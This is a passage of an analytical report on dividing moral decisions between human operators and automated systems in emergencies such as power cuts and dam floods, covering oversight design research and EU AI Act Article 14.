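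It is unclear how much harm the incomplete lists did. Loss of power caused a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production, but FERC and NERC could not separate the effect of deliberate power cuts from that of storm damage. Freezing weather was the main cause of the fall, and 60 per cent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had failed or lost output because of those problems before any deliberate cuts began. Losing gas could still have severe consequences. When the city of Denton lost its supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

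The companies had also planned to rotate the power cuts so that nobody would be without electricity for long, but some people had none for up to four days. The plans assumed much smaller cuts. At the peak, companies had to keep about 28 per cent of demand disconnected, while reserving at least another 25 per cent for the automatic relays and protecting critical customers. If critical lines carried 20 per cent of demand, for illustration, only 55 per cent would remain for rotation. Each of those lines would be off about half the time:

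28 / (100 − 25 − 20) ≈ 0.51

If critical lines carried 35 per cent, the other lines would be off 70 per cent of the time. Protecting one group therefore lengthens everyone else's power cuts, and a list that works well for a two-hour shortage may be unfair in a three-day one. Some companies ended up using lines reserved for the relays, which weakened the last defence against a total blackout.

A rehearsal on this scale might have revealed the problem, but ERCOT had cancelled its winter drills because of the pandemic. A Texas law passed in June 2021 requires officials to map the electricity supply chain and update the map every year. It also requires at least one load-shedding drill each summer and winter, and lets gas facilities count as critical only if they have prepared for bad weather.

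### Wivenhoe Dam, January 2011

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for the Australian city of Brisbane and reduces flooding downstream. These purposes conflict, because a full reservoir is best for water supply and an empty one is best for catching a flood. For floods, the dam's manual ranked the safety of the dam first, then protecting urban areas, then keeping rural bridges open. Four engineers took turns deciding how much water to release.

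This timeline draws on the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021).

| Date in January 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The water is slightly above its normal full level. The engineer on duty delays releases because a flooded creek already threatens a bridge downstream |
| 7 | Forecasts suggest 140 to 300 mm of rain over four days. The gates start to open in the afternoon |
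| 9, afternoon | The engineers confer and decide to hold releases at about 1,400 cubic metres a second, which keeps two major bridges open |
| 9, evening | After more rain, the engineer on duty reports that the aim is now to limit urban flooding, and plans larger releases from noon the next day |
| 11 | Water pours in at up to 11,561 cubic metres a second. The engineers make very large releases to save the dam |

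Large areas of Brisbane and the nearby city of Ipswich flooded. The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry's *Final report* (2012) concluded that the engineers had not complied with the manual, and that the manual needed a thorough review. According to Claims Journal (2012), the commission found that the engineers had used the wrong release strategy before the flooding.

The owners of a flooded sports shop led a class action of about 6,870 people and businesses, who argued that the engineers should have released more water earlier, even if it covered the bridges. In 2019 the trial judge agreed. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), the manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts and to put urban areas before bridges. The judge found them negligent and called their conduct "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted". He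 held their three employers liable: the State of Queensland, the company SunWater, and Seqwater, which owned the dam.

SunWater and the state settled, but Seqwater appealed and won in 2021. The appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take account of forecasts, but disagreed with him about how to predict the water level, which determined the objective the engineers should pursue. The trial judge thought the manual required the engineers to assume that they would release no water in the meantime. The appeal judges thought the engineers could count the releases they expected to make.

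The difference was large. On the evening of 7 January, the dam had about 790,000 megalitres of flood storage left, enough for 140 mm of runoff from the land that drains into it. If the engineers assumed no releases, the forecast rain would very probably fill it. But they planned to build up to releases of about 1,200 cubic metres a second. Over four days, this rate would remove

1,200 × 86,400 × 4 ≈ 415 million cubic metres, or 415,000 megalitres

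That would increase the available storage by about half. With the same forecast and the same ranking of objectives, the engineers would have to flood the bridges to protect the city under one assumption, but could wait under the other. The choice between these seemingly technical conventions therefore partly determines how much risk to the city they should accept to keep the bridges open. The ranking does not settle this, because urban flooding was only a possibility on 7 January.

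The appeal judges also applied a lower standard of care for public authorities, under which Seqwater was liable only if no such authority could properly have considered its conduct reasonable. They thought the engineers should have changed their objective before the meeting on 9 January, but did not consider waiting for it unreasonable enough to meet this test. They also warned against hindsight. Even if the dam had released no water, the rivers below it would have flooded part of the city.

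The appeal therefore showed that experienced judges could disagree about what an apparently clear manual required, even with months of evidence. It did not show that the engineers had made the best choice. If a program had operated the gates, somebody would have had to decide beforehand whether to count future releases. People could then have discussed the question openly, or a programmer could have answered it without realising that it affected anyone's safety.

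### Does an advance rule satisfy the arguments for human judgement?

Texas and Wivenhoe both show that people do not always use time to deliberate well. Planners in Texas had ten years to act on the recommendation about gas facilities. An advance rule still has advantages over a decision made at the control desk. It treats similar cases alike on every shift, and residents can read it, object to it and vote against the people who adopted it. How much these advantages help depends on which argument for human judgement is being considered.

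An advance rule is strongest on responsibility, because if a council adopts a weight of 1,500, the residents of B and C know whom to question. But the council must have understood its choice. Devitt argues that a commander who signs based on selective information is not truly responsible for what follows. The same applies to councillors who approve a formula without learning how many households one ventilator user counts for.

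A council can also weigh the residents' interests for the right moral reasons and commit the city to one of two priorities that are on a par. A rule made in advance can therefore largely satisfy the arguments about motives, hard choices and dignity, unless dignity requires individual attention to each victim.

The argument that no set of rules captures morality is the hardest to answer, even when the weights are learned from many people's judgements. WeBuildAI's models could weigh poverty against travel time, but they could not weigh a feature that nobody had included. This limit is a reason to leave the operator some freedom.

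### When should the operator depart from the rule?

After the Wivenhoe flood, the inquiry recommended that Seqwater consider how much discretion its engineers should have and describe when they may use it. The BNHCRC, an Australian research centre on natural hazards, reproduces the recommendation. A manual that leaves this unclear is unfair to operators, who may be blamed whether they follow it or depart from it.

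The best reason to depart from a rule is a fact that the people who wrote it did not take into account. During the Texas emergency, two local operators in a neighbouring grid region contacted gas companies before cutting power to their facilities. The operators then either left the power on or checked that the facilities had their own generators. They only had to find out whether a planned power cut would cause a bigger shortage, and did not need a different view of what mattered.

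Suppose the council has set *m* at 1,500, so the program recommends cutting off B and C. The operator then learns that five ventilator users from outside the area have moved into a shelter on feeder B. Cutting off B and C would now affect 8 dependent residents, which raises the break-even weight to 9,000 / 4 = 2,250. Because the council's weight is below that, the operator should follow the council's values by overriding the program and cutting off A instead.

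It would be different if the operator simply thought 1,500 was too high. An operator who acts on that opinion replaces a public decision with a private one, and a colleague on the next shift may do the opposite. The operator should argue for a different weight when the council reviews it.

The two kinds of departure can be hard to tell apart when the council has set no weight for the harm, as with the school gym that became a flood shelter. The operator then has to make a moral judgement and should ask what the council would probably have wanted if it had known. If there is time, the operator can telephone someone with the authority to decide. If not, the operator should be free to protect the shelter when leaving it without power would clearly be worse than the alternative. The company should record the reason and have the council review the decision soon afterwards, so that the next operator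 has a rule for shelters.

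## Which control-room designs leave the operator a real choice?

An operator can protect the flood shelter only if the screen shows which district is about to lose power, the operator knows about the shelter, another district can be cut off instead, and there is enough time to switch. A company can give its operators the final say without providing any of this.

### Two tests of human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions for designers:

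- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. The two philosophers give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was really detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A load-shedding program might likewise spare every hospital for years only because the hospitals are on lines with few customers. The company could test this in a simulator by moving a hospital to a busier line and checking whether the program still spares it.

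Neither condition requires the operator to choose anything. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, and a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad goals. If a council has understood and adopted a list, relays that carry it out could meet both conditions with nobody at the desk.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person who oversees a machine needs four things to reliably reduce its risks. Suppose a program proposes to cut off North, and the operator has ten seconds to press "approve" or "reject".

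| Requirement | Meaning | With the ten-second button |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference | Rejecting stops the cut, but the operator cannot pick South instead |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and the options | There is time to read the proposal, but not to check who is at risk |
| Self-control | The person can decide on any available action and carry it out | Possibly, if the operator is rested and no other alarm goes off |
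| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do the job properly | Possibly, but this depends on the operator and the company, not the button |

The operator's causal power can be hard to judge. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work, from an option that is real but unattractive. By that standard, rejecting a necessary power cut and letting the grid collapse is a real option, but it gives the operator no say in which district loses power.

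A quick decision can still be a real one. Sterz and colleagues count someone who slams the stop button in a split second to save a worker from a factory robot as having decided. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pressing a button by reflex when a light goes on is not control. The two views are compatible. The person at the robot can see the danger and knows that stopping is right, but the grid operator has to compare two groups of people who may not even appear on the screen.

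Time pressure can also make bad advice more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, both alone and with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice led them to change a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse, and the experts' estimates were closer to the AI's when time was short.

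A longer time limit would not by itself give the operator a real choice. The dispatchers at Commerce had 16 minutes and working switches, but they did not know the speed of the cars, the slope of the track or the position of the passenger train.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three requirements together make a person morally responsible. An operator who lacks one of them is therefore not responsible for the power cut, whatever is in the company's records. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in a crisis, or rely on someone who has checked, and that designers should make such checks possible. An operator could do the same at the start of a shift by trying, in a test mode, to replace one district with another.

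### Making the system safe first

Automation can give the operator time by stabilising the system with actions that people can undo and leaving the lasting choice to a person. Sterz and colleagues list several controls that would help, including ways to undo a machine's actions, take over by hand or put the system into a fail-safe mode.

On a grid, relays would still cut off the first districts within a second. Once the frequency was stable, the operator would decide which districts should stay disconnected. The operator would have roughly the time until the harm becomes irreversible, minus the time needed to act. If the weakest ventilator battery in the area lasts 60 minutes and reconnecting a district takes 15, the operator has 45 minutes, which is long enough to check the register, telephone the shelter and consult a colleague.

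The evidence for this design is indirect. People under time pressure check less information and rely more on advice, so extra time should help, but only if operators use it. People also tend to prefer inaction in moral dilemmas, so an operator may leave the first districts disconnected because they already are. The company could counter this by rotating the power cuts automatically after 45 minutes unless the operator confirmed another plan.

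Someone must also decide who bears the first, temporary harm. A 20-minute power cut may be trivial for most households but fatal for someone whose medical device has a failed backup battery. In some systems, no available action is both safe and reversible. A dam engineer, for example, can close the gates again but cannot recover the water already released. The design works best where the first harm grows slowly and someone can stop it.

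### Showing the goals and the trade-offs

When there is more time, the operator needs a useful display. Most control-room screens show readings such as voltages, water levels and gate positions. Around 1990 the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design, which also displays the system's purposes and the physical laws that connect those purposes to the readings. On such a display, a dam engineer would see how much storage was left, how fast inflow was using it up, and when the water would threaten the bridges, the city and the dam.

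A display can expose a hidden assumption by plotting a prediction with and without it. In the Wivenhoe case, the judges disagreed about whether the engineers could count future releases when they predicted the water level. A screen that plotted the level both ways would have shown that counting those releases changed which goal came first.

In laboratory experiments with a simulated pair of water tanks, people using ecological displays generally diagnosed faults better than people using conventional ones. But diagnosing faults is a factual task rather than a moral one. A display also shows only what someone has measured or entered, so a building entered as a school gym would still appear as one even if it were being used for something else.

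A related idea is to show the operator a set of plans in which no goal can improve without another suffering. Engineers call this a Pareto front. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) proposes it for grid operators, who could pick the plan that fits their priorities. Suppose a program has found four ways to shed the same amount of load:

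| Plan | Ventilator users without mains power | Homes without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 26,000 |
| 4 | 7 | 27,000 |

The screen can leave out plan 4, because plan 3 is better on both measures. The other three plans all belong on the front. A program with a fixed weight would choose plan 1 if one ventilator user counted for more than 1,500 homes, and plan 2 if one counted for fewer. No weight would make it choose plan 3.

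But suppose the operator knows that a crew nearby has six spare ventilator batteries. Plan 3 then leaves no ventilator user without electricity and keeps 4,000 more homes connected than plan 1. This makes plan 3 the best choice, but a screen that offered only the best plan for each possible weight would have left it out.

Sets of options have drawbacks too. With two goals the front may contain three plans, but with eight it may contain hundreds, and whoever narrows them down makes part of the choice. The goals can also omit something important, such as which district lost power last week. Research is still far from dealing with such choices. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) used a learning program to generate sets of options that were better than those from random sampling. But its test grid had only five nodes, and its goals were technical,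 such as limiting the load on the lines and the number of switching operations.

### Evidence instead of an answer

Most advice systems recommend one option. An interview study took its title from a doctor's complaint about this, *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The system rules out unlikely options but doesn't choose among the rest. The person picks an option to examine, and the system supplies the evidence for and against it.

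Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects one of them, basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the signs for it, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and the signs against it, such as an asymmetric shape and itching. This display also helps the doctor see why a favoured option might be wrong, whereas an explanation of a single recommendation mostly gives reasons why the machine is right.

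Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Experienced fire officers do something similar when they imagine carrying out their first idea and look for what could go wrong.

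The experiments disagree about how much the design helps. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), the design made people more accurate than a recommendation did and reduced their reliance on wrong advice, though they also ignored good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement. Its participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. They could open the evidence with two buttons but engaged with it only superficially.

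The tasks differed, so a direct comparison is risky. But Kornowicz notes that the earlier experiment showed some of the evidence from the start, while in his own, people had to ask for it. This suggests that control-room screens should show the strongest evidence against each option without the operator having to request it.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked beyond accuracy. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes, and people who could only explore the evidence kept about the same standard as people without AI. The measure of this standard is

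c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A lower c means the person says yes more readily.

This matters for moral choices because two equally accurate people can harm different groups. Suppose two engineers each decide whether to open a dam's gates, and the dam is in danger in half the cases.

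| | Opens the gates when the dam is in danger | Opens them needlessly | Correct overall | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 69% | 7% | 81% | 0.5 |
| Second engineer | 93% | 31% | 81% | −0.5 |

An engineer who requires more evidence before flooding the farms will more often leave the town at risk, and one who requires less will more often flood the farms for nothing. How much evidence to require therefore depends partly on how to weigh the town against the farms. In Benk and Miller's experiment, a bare recommendation lowered c, a measure of how much evidence people required, by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who knew more about the task were just as prone to the shift. An interface could likewise change how an engineer weighs the town against the farms, without anyone having decided that it should.

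People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. The extra time is acceptable if the operator has 45 minutes, but not if the limit is ten seconds.

Evaluative AI, by Miller's own assessment, supports trade-offs but does not help determine the values of the people affected. A screen could list "no ventilator users" in favour of cutting off North and "lost power twice this week" against it, but the operator would still have to decide which matters more. If the council has set priorities, the screen should show those too.

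People may welcome an argument against their own view. Park and colleagues built advisers around each participant's values, using everyday dilemmas such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. When participants chose whom to ask, they most often picked the adviser that reasoned from their own priorities to the opposite decision, which received 40 per cent of choices. A control-room program could take the council's priorities and make the best case against the operator's first choice. However, the experiment measured which adviser people preferred, not whether any of them improved a decision.

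### Judging before seeing the advice

An operator could also form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. The hope is that people who have already thought about a case will use the advice to check their judgement rather than replace it.

A trial that appeared on 13 November 2026 gives reason for doubt. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half of the 48 saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

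The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Its accuracy was 90 per cent in the first ten cases, then fell to 60 per cent, 50 per cent and finally zero. In the last ten cases, the sound did not match the picture on the screen.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, those who judged before seeing the advice scored 52 per cent, and those who saw the advice first scored 65 per cent. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be chance, so judging first may not have done any harm, but there was no sign that it helped. The initial answers of people who judged first did not get significantly worse during the trial, so they had better answers before they saw the advice and then gave some of them up.

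They may have had a sensible reason to defer to the AI, like the people who deferred to the robot in the missile experiment. If a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time and assumes their errors are independent, the odds in a disagreement favour the AI by 6 to 1. The mistake was believing the AI was that accurate, and thinking harder about a single heart sound would not have revealed it.

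A series of disagreements could have revealed that the AI had become less reliable. With those accuracies, the doctor and the AI should disagree in about 2 cases out of 10, but in 8 out of 10 if the AI is always wrong. Yet only 12.5 per cent of participants reported the change unprompted, and only 37.5 per cent did so when asked directly about changes.

If operators record their own choice before they see the program's, a computer could count the disagreements and the company could raise an alarm when they become more frequent, even if no single operator notices anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar separate layer of oversight, in which some people monitor a system over many decisions while others deal with individual cases. Choosing first would also give operators some practice at making the decision themselves, and the records would show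 whether an operator who approved a power cut had a view of their own.

A rise in disagreement over moral choices would not show who was wrong. The program's data might be out of date, or operators might no longer share the council's priorities, and the council should know in either case.

### Shifting control with workload

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between the operator and the machine during a shift. The machine takes over some tasks when alarms pile up and hands them back when things are quiet. The trigger may be the number of alarms or a sign of stress in the operator.

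Handing work back to operators seems to keep them alert. In an experiment that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1996, people monitored an automated task in a flight simulator. Those who temporarily did the task by hand were better at spotting the automation's failures afterwards.

Taking work away from operators is riskier when the work includes moral choices, because trade-offs between people's safety tend to arise when a system is overloaded. If the program takes over whatever is most demanding, operators will decide which district loses power only on calm evenings, and not during a storm. The designer can avoid this by deciding in advance which tasks the program may take over. In a storm it could silence minor alarms, answer routine messages and keep the voltage within limits, leaving the operator free to think about who should lose power.

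People also have to know who is in charge of what. If the program hands the task of choosing districts back to the operator and the operator doesn't notice, there may be nobody choosing them.

### Facts or values?

Most of the experiments on these designs used tasks with right answers.

| Design | What the studies used | Was there a conflict of values? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the system safe first | Studies of time pressure, not of the design itself | Not in the pathology study |
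| Ecological displays | Faults in simulated water tanks | No |
| Sets of options | A small simulated grid with technical goals | No |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Word puzzles, prices and incomes | No |
| Advisers that argue the other side | Everyday personal dilemmas | Yes, but without any danger to other people |
| Judging before seeing advice | Heart sounds | No |
| Adaptive automation | Failures in a flight simulator | No |

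The studies of conflicts closer to an operator's, such as those about missiles, trolleys and wartime deaths, tested the effect of recommendations. They show that advice can change people's moral choices, but they don't show which of these designs would protect an operator's own judgement.

Researchers could compare the designs on moral choices, even without agreed right answers, by applying the tracking condition to the operator and the machine together. Operators would go through a simulated emergency twice, some weeks apart. One version would change a relevant fact, such as whether a gym has become a shelter. Another would change only the order or labels of the options. Under a good design, operators' choices would respond to the shelter but not to the labels. Asking operators to explain their choices afterwards would show whether they had noticed the people at risk.

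### How many systems can one person supervise?

All of these designs fail if the operator has too much to watch. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can supervise from how long each runs by itself and how long it takes to help one:

number of machines = (time running alone + time to help) / time to help

If a driverless car runs for 19.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person can supervise 40 cars. If something goes wrong across the city and each car needs help after 90 seconds, the same person can keep up with only four.

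This kind of problem occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation caused a large power cut and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Some cars stood still and added to the congestion.

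Each stopped car was in what its designers would normally regard as a safe state. The passengers were safe, but the cars took up road space that other people needed, possibly including ambulances. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This is sensible for a routine question, such as whether to cross an empty junction, but it would be a poor answer if the staff had been deciding whom to put at risk.

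Control rooms face the same kind of surge, because one storm can damage many lines at once. Suppose a program proposes 12 power cuts in ten minutes and each deserves five minutes' thought, so the operator can consider only two. If every cut needs approval, the other ten wait while lines overload. If cuts go ahead unless the operator objects, ten districts lose power through cuts that nobody considered. A company that wants people to make these choices has to have enough staff available for a storm, for example by keeping trained colleagues on call, or have the program combine the 12 proposals into a few plans that an operator can compare. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the general point that involving a person guarantees little when machines work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

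In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this frustrating and ineffective. They thought it better to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

A longer study by some of the same researchers suggests that operators need to see the results of what they do. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing a teaching assistant program's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. A filter for choosing conversations and a way to share cases with colleagues helped, but better screens could not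 make up for the missing feedback. The study was small and no lives were at stake, but grid operators who never learn what happened in the districts they cut off are in a similar position, and their company could give them that information.

### Practice and training

Operators also need to be able to act when the automation fails or gives bad advice. In *Staying on Top of Automation*, Daeunert (2024) expects operators who follow a bad recommendation to be told that a trained person should have known better, and those who wrongly reject a good one to be told that the company installed the system for a reason. Daeunert, a former safety manager of Frankfurt airport's control tower, recommends regular practice without the automated aids, because only people who can do the work themselves can recognise a false suggestion. He admits that pressure to cut costs tends to erode such training.

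If the program usually chooses better than operators do, letting them practise on real emergencies would put the public at risk, but they could draw up their own plans on quiet days and compare them with the program's. Sterz and colleagues also recommend exposing people to the system's errors during training. It seems sensible to include a program that gets steadily worse, because participants in the heart-sound trial found this very hard to notice.

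Moral decisions seldom appear in such training. The safety culture programme at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, is an exception. It developed moral dilemmas from realistic situations and used them in workshops to bring out people's assumptions and values. *Competency and Moral Dilemmas* (Shorrock, Wennerberg and Licu, 2018) contains 13 of them, each ending with "What would you do?"

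Most of the cases concern conduct at work, not emergencies. In one, a technician sees colleagues work on a 3,000-volt circuit in gloves certified for 1,000 volts, and expects them to shut out anyone who reports it. In another, a controller sees a close friend make a mistake that nobody else will discover.

Two cases come closer to live operations. In the first, a supervisor ranked near the bottom of a league table for delays has to decide whether to divert traffic in bad weather. The supervisor thinks it is safe not to divert it, but would probably do so if the table did not exist. In the second, a controller believes a new procedure will probably lead to an incident, but will take the blame if they ignore it and something goes wrong.

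The article does not report whether the workshops changed anyone's decisions. Even so, the league table is an example of a problem that no screen at the control desk would fix. Meeting Sterz and colleagues' requirement of fitting intentions depends partly on what the company rewards. A supervisor who fears embarrassment over delays may choose badly even with all the time and information they need.

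A grid company could run similar workshops about emergencies. Each operator would first write down separately which of two districts they would cut off and why. If they disagreed about facts, the company could improve its data, and if they disagreed about values, it could ask the council for a rule before the next storm.

### What operators want

Researchers have rarely asked operators what they want from new technology. In *Autonomy and Safety*, Flegel, Wessel and colleagues (2023) surveyed 155 operators in Germany, most of them in emergency services and the rest in public utilities or maritime traffic. The operators rated eight imaginary assistants, including one that would hold back unimportant messages during a team briefing and another that would monitor operators' breathing for signs of stress and pass work to colleagues.

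For all eight assistants, operators' wish to have the assistant correlated more strongly with whether they thought it preserved their autonomy (0.40 to 0.63) than with whether they thought it improved safety (0.23 to 0.39). The assistant that shifted work according to stress had the weakest correlation with autonomy, at 0.40, but its correlation with safety was still lower, at 0.34.

These are correlations, so they do not prove that threats to autonomy cause operators to reject a system. The participants were volunteers, 151 of the 155 were men, and nobody used a working version of the assistants. Flegel and colleagues suggest that operators may also value autonomy for safety, because they expect to need it in exceptional situations.

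The survey also had no questions about moral choices. An operator who wants to decide when to take a message may be glad to leave the choice between two districts to someone else. Park and colleagues' participants were wary of letting an AI act for them, but their dilemmas were personal. An operator decides for strangers and may have to live with the result, so before a company designs a control room around its operators' judgement, it should ask them which decisions they want to make.

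## What do laws and operating rules require of the human?

Some laws already require a person who can intervene, which limits how companies and operators can divide decisions between people and machines. The most detailed is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), whose Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

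### Article 14, item by item

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists five things overseers must be able to do. The examples apply them to a program that chooses which district loses power.

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the grid operator's desk |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour | Know that the program's register of ventilator users may be a month old |
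| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Remember that a program that has been right all year may be wrong tonight |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "low impact" refers to homes or to medical risk |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Keep North connected and cut off South |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the program without leaving the lines overloaded |

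Item (b) is weak protection against automation bias. It requires only that people remain aware of the bias, and research suggests that even training does little to remove it. Item (e) depends on there being a safe state. If the grid is short of power and the program is stopped, somebody else has to quickly choose which district loses power.

An operator on the loop can satisfy all five items, because none of them requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. It requires no such approval before a program cuts power to a district. The need to act quickly can justify this on a failing grid, but hardly when a dispatcher has a minute or two to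 compare waiting patients.

The Act also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

### Which control rooms the Act covers, and when

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Two of its entries concern control rooms:

- AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
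- AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, or triage emergency patients.

The second entry would cover programs like those in the Copenhagen and Swedish dispatch trials. The first is harder to apply. It mentions water supply but not flood control, so it could either include or exclude a dam like Wivenhoe. Neither entry mentions railways or air traffic control, which have their own European safety laws. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, the sectoral laws that the Act lists are expected to include matching requirements "in due course".

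The same regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component" to cover only systems that their suppliers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as optimising performance, automation or assisting users. A supplier who advertises that a load-shedding program protects ventilator users has probably described a safety component, but one who sells much the same program as a way to rotate power cuts efficiently could argue that it is not one, even though both programs decide who loses power.

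The Act does not cover fixed relays, because it does not treat a system as AI if people wrote all its rules. This exempts the relays that can disconnect nearly half of a European country's electricity demand, although the lists of what they disconnect may contain the most important moral choice on the grid.

Under the 2024 timetable, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervisory bodies.

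Those standards are supposed to tell companies how to comply. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody explains how to carry out the oversight duty or enforce it. That is a fair criticism of Article 14, which sets no minimum time for a decision and no share of errors that an overseer should catch.

### Does any clause require moral judgement?

Most of Article 14 is about noticing when a system malfunctions or when its output misleads people. Item (d) is broader because it does not restrict the operator's reasons for overriding the system, so an operator could reject a recommendation that is factually correct but seems unjust. Item (d) requires the system to allow this, but it does not require the operator to consider justice.

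The reference to fundamental rights also extends oversight beyond malfunctions. Suppose a program works as its designers intended but keeps cutting off the district where most of the city's disabled residents live. An operator who notices this has found a possible risk to the right to equal treatment. But Article 14 does not tell the operator how to weigh one group's safety against another's, or require anyone to settle the question beforehand.

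The 2024 Act also requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using many high-risk systems. The assessment must cover the groups likely to be affected, the harm they might suffer and the arrangements for human oversight. But the Act exempts critical infrastructure from this duty, so an ambulance service would have to make the assessment but a grid company would not.

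The Act makes the same exception to the right to an explanation. A patient who waited too long for an ambulance might be able to demand an account of the program's part in the decision, but the family of someone who died when their ventilator lost power could not do so under this Act.

### Authority to break the rules

Aviation law lets a person overrule rules, whereas Article 14 is about overruling a machine. Section 91.3 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The regulator can then require a written report.

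This authority can leave room for moral judgement. In January 2009 Captain Chesley Sullenberger's aircraft lost thrust in both engines over New York. Controllers offered him runways, but he landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. He later explained that if he had tried for a runway and fallen short, he could have killed people on the ground as well. No regulation specified how he should weigh the safety of people on the ground against that of his passengers.

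Grid operators in North America have a different kind of authority. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. One of them, TOP-001, requires each transmission operator to act to keep its part of the grid reliable, either directly or by instructing others. A local power company must obey such an instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. In these standards, a "transmission operator" is an organisation, which acts through the certified staff at its control desks.

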